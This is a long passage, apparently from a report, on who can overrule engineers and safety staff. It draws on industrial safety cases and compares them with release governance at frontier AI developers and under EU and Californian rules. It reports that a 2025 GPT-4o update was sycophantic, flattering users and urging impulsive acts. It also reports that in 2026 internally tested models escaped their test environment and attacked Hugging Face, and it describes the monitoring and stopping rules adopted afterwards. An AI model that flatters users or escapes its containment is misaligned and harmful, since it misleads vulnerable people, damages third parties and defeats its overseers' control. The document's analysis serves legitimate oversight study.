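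Several of the larger companies had formal routes for dissent, but engineers hardly ever used them for technical questions. At one company, an employee could put a form in a special box, and the person he was complaining about had to reply within a fixed number of days. A group leader there could remember one engineer using it, over a screw he thought was loose.

Engineers with a concern brought in other people who knew about the problem. One described writing a note to his boss that restated his concern and copying it to many others, including his boss's counterpart in the next department. Colleagues did not see this as disloyal, but some managers resented engineers who went over their heads. A note like that would have been useful at Thiokol, where the engineers' objections never reached the launch director. Managers could also bring in other people. Asked when an engineer should have the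 last word, one manager replied that you can always get a second opinion.

Amoco Chemical, which worked with more dangerous materials, had a more formal review called a hazard and operability study. Before the company built an installation, a team of experienced engineers who had played no part in the design looked for flaws in every aspect of it, usually for one to four months. A second team, with only one member from the first, then had to answer each of what might be several hundred recommendations. It had to justify any rejection in writing, so managers could still override the reviewers but had to leave a record of their reasons. The company kept both teams' documents at its head office.

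The same review worked less well on existing plants, where the recommendations went to an engineer who already had many ordinary work orders to deal with. Several managers told the interviewers that such a study would have prevented the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Davis thought they could be right if Union Carbide had done the study before building the plant. If it had done the study afterwards, the recommendations might still not have been carried out by the night of the disaster.

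### The company where communication failed

One of the ten companies, which Davis calls Company B, had a communication problem much like the one Richard Feynman reported at NASA. Outwardly it resembled the other customer-oriented companies, in that it usually worked by consensus and held frequent review meetings where engineers could raise technical disagreements.

Company B's managers all said they never withheld technical information from engineers, while nearly all its engineers said the managers did. The engineers' examples included costs, a possible overseas buyer for a new technology, and earlier complaints about a fault that the company thought it had fixed. The managers apparently withheld this information because they did not consider it relevant to engineering. Managers also had better benefits and offices, and one engineer described the two groups as separate camps. Senior managers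 interfered in technical details. An engineer who had worked there for almost a decade remembered them dismissing results by saying the data must be wrong, although he said this now happened less often.

Some of these managers had been engineers, one until a few weeks before his interview. Neither their technical background nor the review meetings prevented the problem. Nobody knows how common such companies are. Even in a random sample, finding one such company among ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and this sample probably left out some of the worst employers.

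### An oil company's asymmetrical matrix

Monteiro and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion about managers who are accountable for delivery. In 2016 and 2017 they sat in on meetings, interviewed staff and read documents at an unnamed oil and gas company. Its operating units were largely autonomous, and company policy made their managers responsible for identifying hazards and controlling risks.

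Each unit had a safety manager, who worked for the unit's general manager and had a secondary link to the safety department at headquarters. The company had introduced this matrix to bring safety under more central control. But the general manager was still the safety manager's only real boss, and headquarters could do little more than write standards, advise and audit. Monteiro and colleagues call this an asymmetrical matrix, because the boss who sets the goals and controls the rewards prevails over the other.

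At about the same time, the company reorganised its personnel function to give headquarters the stronger line of authority in the matrix. The personnel manager in each unit answered to headquarters and merely provided services to the unit. The company did this to standardise its practices, which could also save money. As a result, a personnel manager had more independence from the local boss than a safety manager did.

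Weak central control also let the units seek more favourable advice. Two departments outside the units employed experts on preventing major accidents, and if one expert gave unwelcome advice, a unit would sometimes ask the other. This was a worse use of a second opinion than that of Davis's manager, because the unit could follow whichever advice it preferred. An unsafe proposal could then go ahead if only one expert made a mistake, rather than both. The experts began meeting informally to compare the questions they had received and avoid giving different answers.

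### A missing pump, a waiver and a bolting procedure

Monteiro and colleagues describe three cases. No manager openly overrode an engineer in any of them. In the first, two production facilities in different units each had a safety system that pumped fluid in an emergency, and each system's spare pump was out for repairs. One facility still had the one working pump it needed, and the other still had the two it needed.

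Company rules required a risk analysis for any change that affected the reliability of such a system. Staff at the first facility decided that losing the spare was a change, analysed the risk and paid for an expensive temporary backup. Staff at the second filled in the form, decided that nothing had changed because the remaining pumps could meet the demand, and kept operating for almost two months. The regulator discovered the difference during inspections and shut the second facility until it repaired the pump or analysed the risk.

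The researchers did not calculate which facility was in more danger, but a simple example suggests that it was the second, which did nothing. Suppose each pump fails to start one time in 20, independently of the others. Losing the spare then raises the chance that the system fails from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent at the first facility, and from about 0.7 to almost 10 per cent at the second. An expert from headquarters might have seen this at once, but the structure allowed the mistake because nobody had to ask one. It did not make the mistake inevitable, since the first facility had the same reporting lines and got the answer right.

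The second case was a waiver. During certain work on wells that produce a mixture of water, oil, gas and debris, a vessel separates the gas so that a flare can burn it. The company's standard had required this equipment only for wells with a lot of gas, but senior engineers at headquarters had revised it to cover every such job. The contract for the drilling facilities did not supply enough flares. The local unit assessed the risk of releasing the gas unburned at one well instead of changing the contract. That well had so much gas that even the old standard would have required a flare.

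The local team judged the risk acceptable as long as someone checked the air with portable gas detectors and stopped work if the gas neared a flammable level. The local manager had the power to approve the waiver, and nobody consulted the engineers who had written the standard. The unit approved three similar waivers within two months. On the day of the accident, nobody monitored the gas. Two hours after work began, a gas cloud caught fire and severely injured two operators.

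This is the clearest of the three cases because the company had one group write the requirement and let another waive it. The shuttle programme also granted its own waivers, while a submarine programme manager in the US Navy has to ask a technical authority for one. An independent engineer might still have approved the waiver, but would have had no flare contract to protect.

The third case ended without an accident. Before shutting a plant down for maintenance, crews sometimes removed the bolts from pressurised pipe joints one at a time, then cleaned, greased and replaced them. This "hot bolting" prevented later delays but could cause a leak. The director of exploration and production and one of his senior managers had asked the safety department at headquarters to look for bad maintenance practices. The department's expert found that the company's procedure omitted important requirements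 of the American standard it was based on. He recommended stopping the work at once, and the two executives agreed, although the delay was costly.

Monteiro and colleagues see this as proof that good leaders are not enough, because the safety managers in the units had never questioned the procedure. They argue that, even without pressure, people who depend on the local manager's approval do not want to report an intolerable risk, so they call it moderate, and after a while nobody questions the practice. But the case also supports the opposite view, since the existing structure worked once two executives asked for bad news and acted on it. A central maintenance department serving all the units had written the faulty procedure, so centralisation had spread the error. The researchers could reply that this department belonged to the business side and that no independent safety office checked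 its work.

The cases were chosen to illustrate an argument that Hopkins had already made about BP, and they included no centralised company for comparison. The fieldwork shows convincingly how a safety manager can lose influence without anyone overruling him, but it does not establish how much safer another structure would have been.

### Local experts with a boss elsewhere

In the second part of their study, Monteiro and colleagues propose basing safety experts at the operating units, where they could spot problems early. But the experts would report to senior specialists, through a separate line that ran to the top of the company. BP adopted much the same design after its 2010 blowout.

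Hopkins and his co-authors argue that a company's structure shapes its culture. If a local manager can settle a safety question alone, experts have less influence on the answer, and the engineering gets worse. When managers often decide this way, it becomes the normal way of working, which investigators later describe as a poor safety culture. On this view, urging people to speak up will achieve little while the person they must contradict controls their careers. The researchers add that companies tend to resist central control of risk until they have had a major accident.

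The companies Davis studied don't fit this argument well. Their engineers worked under managers who were responsible for delivery, and most said that those managers listened. The two studies may have found different kinds of company, but the engineers also had different jobs. A design engineer who disagrees with his manager about a part can often settle it with a test. A safety manager who thinks a gas release is too dangerous is arguing about a rare event, and the work will probably go well on the day even if he is right. Consensus is harder to reach when no quick test can show who is right, and an independent role is most useful in those cases.

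### Influence without formal authority

Monteiro and colleagues accept that reporting lines are only a rough guide to influence. Safety specialists at headquarters can sway decisions in the units more if they have more expertise and personal prestige, whatever their formal position. A company could therefore strengthen the weaker side of a matrix by choosing its specialists carefully, but this would not give them the authority to stop a dangerous decision.

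A company also cannot transfer one specialist's credibility to the next person in the job. A respected engineer who gets results by informal means may hide a fault in the structure, because his superiors see only that problems are being solved. When he leaves, his successor inherits only the formal powers. A company can lose the support of an executive in the same way. If the director who stopped the hot bolting had moved to another post, the safety department would have been left with only its right to give advice.

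Davis's interviews and the oil company fieldwork both suggest that an engineer's position on the organisation chart does not fully determine their influence, and that senior people who want to hear objections can make a weak role effective. Both studies examine influence and do not measure how often accidents happen. More influence should reduce unsafe releases if the engineers are right, but it will add needless holds if they are too cautious. Even the decision to stop the hot bolting, which the researchers plainly admired, may have been needless, since nobody can know whether a joint would have leaked.

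## Who may release a model at the frontier AI developers

The safety managers at the oil company that Monteiro and colleagues studied could advise a local manager but had little power to stop him. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly put their safety specialists in a similar position when a new model is ready. Their published policies on severe risks mainly cover what to test and what precautions to take. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted nine policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and twelve with precautions for deployment in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A threshold does not determine who may release a model when the people who tested it object.

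OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an unusually well-documented procedure, partly because two state governments made it put some commitments in writing.

### How a release moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the procedure. Its latest published version, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

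If OpenAI wants to release a model that might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, staff first run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, which may involve outside experts.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists how the harm could occur, the safeguard against each route, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

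The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

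The Safety Advisory Group is therefore an adviser, the weakest of the five arrangements compared at the start. It has some advantages over NASA's advisory panel of 1986, which never examined the booster joint. The group must receive reports on every covered model, and OpenAI has committed to documenting its decisions and reasoning. The group also makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, so a product manager cannot avoid a review just by arguing that a model is a minor update.

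But the executive whose releases the group reviews also appoints its members. Gujarat's factories similarly chose their own auditors, and got lenient audits. Members with a one-year term may also wonder whether they will be reappointed if they repeatedly make unwelcome recommendations. The comparison with Gujarat is limited, since the auditors competed for business and the group's members presumably have other jobs at OpenAI.

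The chief executive is responsible for the company's products and revenue, and he also decides whether the products' risks are acceptable. Under the framework, a High model must have sufficient safeguards, and the group judges whether it does. The framework does not specify what happens if the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagrees. His power to make "all final decisions" suggests that his view would prevail unless the board intervened.

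### Who can change or relax the rules

Before *Columbia*, the shuttle programme owned its technical requirements and could waive them. OpenAI's leadership has a similar power over the *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides.

The framework also defines one kind of waiver in advance, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

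Engineers at NASA or in the submarine programme would recognise this clause as a waiver with conditions attached, though the public announcement makes it harder to hide than the shuttle's waivers were. It also has a different justification. A submarine builder asks for a waiver because a weld is thinner than specified, and a technical authority judges whether the weld is still safe. An engineer can't learn whether a model is safe from a rival's behaviour, although that behaviour does affect how much harm one more model would add. The clause therefore brings competition into the technical judgement, and the people who would apply it are also competing.

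### What an objecting employee can do

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lets any employee report a suspected violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. Roger Boisjoly had no such right at Thiokol, and he did not see the company's final chart until the day after the *Challenger* teleconference.

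This route works well for someone who thinks a colleague has skipped a required test. It is less suited to an engineer who agrees that everyone followed the procedure but thinks the conclusion is wrong. NASA's dissent process covers that case.

The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs, and the published framework does not require dissenting members' views to accompany the group's recommendation. Leadership could therefore receive a recommendation to release a model without learning that half the group opposed it. Thiokol's 1986 fax to NASA recommending the Challenger launch similarly omitted its engineers' opposition. Requiring members to record their votes and reasons would take very little effort, and OpenAI may already do this internally.

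### The committee that can halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the chief executive in release decisions.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

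Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI strengthened these powers on paper in October 2025, when it reorganised and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits the company to a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

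An approval right is stronger than a power to reverse, because the release must wait for the committee's approval, as a submarine must wait for its certificate. If the board can only reverse a decision, the release goes ahead unless the directors learn of a problem and act in time. The memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with practice before the reorganisation, so the committee may already have worked this way. But the contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval or what happens if the committee is slow to respond.

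The power to halt a release that meets the thresholds is valuable because company staff choose the thresholds and the tests, and a test can only measure dangers that somebody has thought of. At Thiokol, Boisjoly had a serious concern about cold O-rings but no number to support it. An OpenAI engineer in the same position could lose the argument inside the company because every score was below its limit, but the committee could still halt the release if it heard about the concern.

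The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Delaware attorney general also described a power to stop a new product. In the same article, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter has since testified, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the reorganisation. He added that the committee's requests for more data had led to delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

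Few of the organisations in the earlier sections had a comparable record of delays, and NASA's safety offices had none before either shuttle loss. The testimony is hard to interpret, because Kolter gave few details of when or why the committee acted. An absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee's authority, or that the committee asks for delays only when they are willing to wait.

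### How independent the committee is

The committee is independent of the company by some measures and closely tied to it by others. Its members are directors of the foundation, whose board appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under the agreement with California, directors dealing with safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A company director would normally have to weigh those interests, so this rule removes a legal argument for deferring to the product side of the business.

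The rule does not remove the incentives. For most of the year after the reorganisation, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. A director on both boards might approve a sales target and then have to decide whether to delay the model meant to meet it. Not For Private Gain also points out that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards and run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The group opposes the reorganisation, but anyone can check these facts about the board's membership.

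The foundation has its own financial interest in the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion in 2026 that will fund its charitable work. If a long delay reduced the company's value, the foundation would have less to give away. A director who cares only about the mission could sincerely see that as a reason to release a model.

Both states had anticipated the overlap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the foundation had to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he appears to meet the requirement.

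Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the US government body that evaluates frontier models. His appointment gives the committee a second technical expert, who can question a safety report's methods instead of relying on the staff's summary. He keeps his government post but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

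If the three other members from 2024 still serve, two of the committee's five members now sit only on the foundation's board, and the other three could outvote them.

A committee also needs information. Kolter has the right to attend the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives whatever the board receives on AI safety and security. But the committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Most of what it sees comes from the staff and executives whose decisions it reviews. The shuttle's safety officers depended on the programme's analysis in the same way before the loss of *Columbia*.

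Under the agreement with California, the company must supply the foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore ask for a few engineers and enough computing power to repeat the most important tests. Those engineers would still be employees with careers at the company, like the "trusted agents" who did the work for NASA's warrant holders. The committee could avoid that problem by hiring a small staff of its own.

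California gave the committee's powers some protection from later executives. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes about the agreement go to a court in San Francisco. But the agreement requires only notice, so the attorney general would need other grounds to block a change. In November 2026 the state sued both the company and the foundation that oversees it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies when it tested dangerous models. No court has ruled on the allegations.

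### New stages and stopping rules in 2026

The *Preparedness Framework* mainly covers public releases. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An approval just before public release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident, and OpenAI has since added controls earlier in development.

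OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stopping rule for training and testing. Under this rule, monitors examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all receive an alert. If these teams cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the training or testing.

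This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, where Thiokol's engineers had always thought it lay until the night before the Challenger launch. It also lets working engineers stop work without persuading an executive. A pause in training probably costs much less than a cancelled product launch, so managers have less reason to resist it. OpenAI has not said publicly who may restart the work or whether a senior researcher can overrule the pause.

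OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The company hopes to work up to full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Nimrod also had a safety case, but it was full of errors that its independent adviser did not catch, so much will depend on who tries to find fault with OpenAI's.

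By November, OpenAI had divided development into three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to others. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open whether the group sees every decision, and OpenAI does not name the person who decides at each stage.

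It is also somewhat unclear who supplies the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and told Constantin that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate risks. A specialist inside such a team probably knows the technology better, but may also be less willing to delay colleagues' work. Reporting to the head of safety should reduce that reluctance.

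OpenAI had planned to update its written framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a model that rating for the first time, in cybersecurity, the April 2025 framework was still the published version. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and dated most of its content to 2023. OpenAI therefore chose the safeguards for its first Critical model while the model was already in development. People who set a requirement at that point know how much it will delay them, which is one reason the US Navy sets its submarine requirements beforehand.

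### Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether to release a model. Before they decided, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. Staff also gathered comments from internal and outside experts.

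The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, and telling the board about serious violations. If both people had to agree to a release, the officer could stop it by withholding approval. That would give him more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can bypass.

The officer, however, worked inside the part of the company that builds the models. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models very well and has the standing to disagree with a chief executive, but also has a large stake in the success of the research. By the definitions used for NASA and Boeing, he and the chief executive both held hybrid roles, and even combined, those roles were not independent.

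Naval Reactors shows that such an arrangement can work when the person in charge has deep technical knowledge and hears every objection. But its director also has an eight-year term and doesn't have to beat competitors to market. A founder may stay that long, but Anthropic does face competitors.

If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company designed it to elect a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. Under the 2025 policy, the trust received notice of a release but had no vote on it. Its influence was indirect, through the directors it chose. Those directors could replace a chief executive who ignored serious warnings, but that would be slow if a model were due out the same week.

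Anthropic's staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer himself. The company also promised to protect people from retaliation for reporting violations. The main weakness is that ordinary reports went to one of the two people who had approved the release. An engineer who thought the approval was a mistake would have had to ask the officer to reconsider his own decision, or else describe it as misconduct and go to the board.

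### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in 2025 that give less detail about who decides whether to release a model. The companies may have changed their procedures since then.

Google DeepMind required a safety case for a model that reached one of its critical capability levels. An "appropriate" governance body within the company had to find the case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind has several such bodies, including a safety council led by its co-founder Shane Legg. A council makes it less likely that one executive's change of mind will determine whether a model is released, but its members work for the company whose model they are judging.

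Meta's reviewers came from several disciplines, and a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further precautions. Microsoft left the release decision to executive officers or their delegates. Amazon's senior leaders had to approve the safeguards for a model with critical capabilities. xAI planned to give named employees responsibility for particular risks.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Does the decider also answer for products? | Published route for objections | Type of role |
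|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The foundation's board; its safety committee can halt a release | Yes | Raising Concerns Policy, open to any employee | Advisory group, hybrid decider, partly independent veto |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named; the board and trust receive notice first | Yes | Anonymous report to the officer, or to the board about the officer | Hybrid |
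| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A governance body inside the company | Nobody named | Some members do | None in the framework | Hybrid |
| Meta (2025) | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Nobody named | Yes | None in the framework | Hybrid |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named | Yes | Existing company channels, with an option to stay anonymous | Hybrid |
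| Amazon (2025) | Staff who evaluate the model | Senior leaders | Nobody named | Yes | None in the framework | Hybrid |
| xAI (2025) | Employees responsible for each risk | Nobody named | Nobody named | Unclear | Reports to government agencies | Unclear |

Every developer that named a decision-maker gave the first decision to people inside the company, most of whom are also responsible for its products. Only OpenAI's published rules give a body above the executives the power to stop a particular model. The boards of the other companies could presumably intervene, since a board can usually instruct or dismiss a chief executive. But without a rule that sends them the safety evidence before release, they may learn of it too late, as the shuttle's launch director did.

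There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with executives. A model can have millions of users and thousands of possible uses, and someone has to weigh the harm of releasing it against the harm of withholding a useful product. But Aghion and Tirole's case for delegating unfamiliar work also applies here. People who test a new model for dangerous abilities are usually trying to discover something nobody knows yet, and they may look less hard if they expect the chief executive to overrule them.

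### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's main rules on internal responsibility are in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

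That chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts. The board or a similar body oversees how the company manages them. Executives own the risks, which includes deciding how to respond. At least one member of senior management supports and monitors the work, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the process is sound.

Under the code, the executive who monitors risk must not also be in charge of core business activities that may create it, such as research or product development. A chief science officer who directs research could not hold this post, but could still own a risk and take part in the release decision. The code requires companies to give these roles enough staff, money and computing power, but it does not require the monitoring executive's consent for a release.

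A signatory may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, using criteria it writes itself. Outside evaluators must usually test the most capable models, but they cannot veto a release. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but does not require companies to get the Commission's approval before releasing one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures these processes are carried out. The law does not specify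 who should make the decision or to whom that person should report.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, described the requirement to Fortune (2026) as a very low floor, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, changing it when necessary. He was accusing OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard with one release. His description is fair for the release decision. A company's framework could unwisely give every decision to the head of sales and still satisfy the rule on describing its governance.

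The law may even discourage companies from promising more. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and under the EU code. Its section on responsibility names the legal entities that must comply and assigns European oversight to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. For detail on release decisions, it refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the new document, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight".

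Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates the new document, but the group notes that several commitments appear only in the old one, including the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) replies in effect that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

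The loss may be smaller in some places than the group suggests. Under the old framework, OpenAI works with outside testers only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The group nevertheless complains that the new document only allows for outside testing, where the old one commits OpenAI to it. The omission of the advisory group's role is more serious, because that part of the procedure puts safety staff between a model and its release. A court would have to decide whether a reference to an appendix makes that appendix legally binding.

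Both sets of rules do more to protect the people who object. Under SB 53, a developer may not stop employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and may not punish them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

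Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports and responses to their officers and directors quarterly. These requirements address two failures at Boeing, the board's silence after Ed Pierson's warning and the uncertain follow-up of concerns raised with managers. However, quarterly reporting is too slow for a dispute over next week's release. Engineers outside the safety teams may also not qualify for protection.

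Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against workers who report severe risks to the authorities, and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. The code also encourages signatories to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to give risk assessors enough independence. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act.

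These protections could make engineers more willing to speak. SB 53 forbids a company to punish an employee responsible for assessing critical safety risks if she tells someone with the authority to investigate that a model poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. But under either set of rules, the company's executives can still release the model on the same day they hear and record her objection.

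## AI release decisions on record and what outside reviewers found

Executives may still release a model over an employee's objection, and frontier developers seldom explain how they make release decisions. OpenAI, however, has described two of its own in some detail. It released one model and regretted it within days, and it held another back for several weeks.

### An update that felt slightly off

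On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could harm someone who turned to it for advice in a crisis. OpenAI withdrew it a few days later and published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

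Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of a model's abilities, had experienced model designers talk to it, ran safety tests, and then tried the model on a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for problems such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy.

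OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. These impressions were the only grounds for holding the update back, and OpenAI launched it because users had liked it. The company now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

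The trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this probably made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A model trained partly on approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. The users in the trial were outside the company and had no deadline to meet, but the fault they were supposed to reveal tended to make them rate the model too highly. The testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles rather than by how much they enjoyed using it.

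Like Roger Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch, the testers could not quantify their concern, but he had said plainly that the launch was unsafe, and they had not said that about the update. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, expresses sympathy for whoever had to weigh the testers' unease. Odd models are common during development, and people who look for a fault can talk themselves into finding one or into dismissing it.

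OpenAI wrote "we decided" without saying who approved the launch. Public statements by its staff, collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, explain the fault but not the decision to launch. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company had not used enough nuance when it drew on user feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a standing instruction that had unintended effects. No later reporting appears to have identified who made the decision, so it is unclear whether a manager overrode the testers or the testers agreed that the evidence favoured a launch.

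OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Somebody must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can block the launch. OpenAI also committed to stopping a launch on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. These rules change the grounds for stopping a launch but do not specify who weighs them, or whether that person is also responsible for the launch date.

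The new rule will cause some needless holds. Suppose 5 in every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and the testers feel uneasy about 70 per cent of the faulty ones and 20 per cent of the good ones. They will be uneasy about 3.5 faulty updates and 19 good ones, so only about 16 per cent of their warnings will be correct. Holding back every update that worries them would delay more than five good updates for each bad one it stopped. That is reasonable if a delay means another week of testing, though a company racing a competitor might disagree.

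Moving the decision outside the product line might not have helped much in April 2025. An independent approver would have seen the same good scores and the same vague unease, with no rule requiring action on the unease. OpenAI could also undo its mistake, unlike the people who launched *Challenger*. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and by Tuesday the old version was back. A company that can reverse a release this quickly has less need for a perfect approval process, provided the harm in the meantime is small. This reasoning does not hold for a model that could help an attacker break into a power station on its first day.

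### The weeks before Astra

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the tasks one at a time and restarted those that met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to Fortune (2026), it deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

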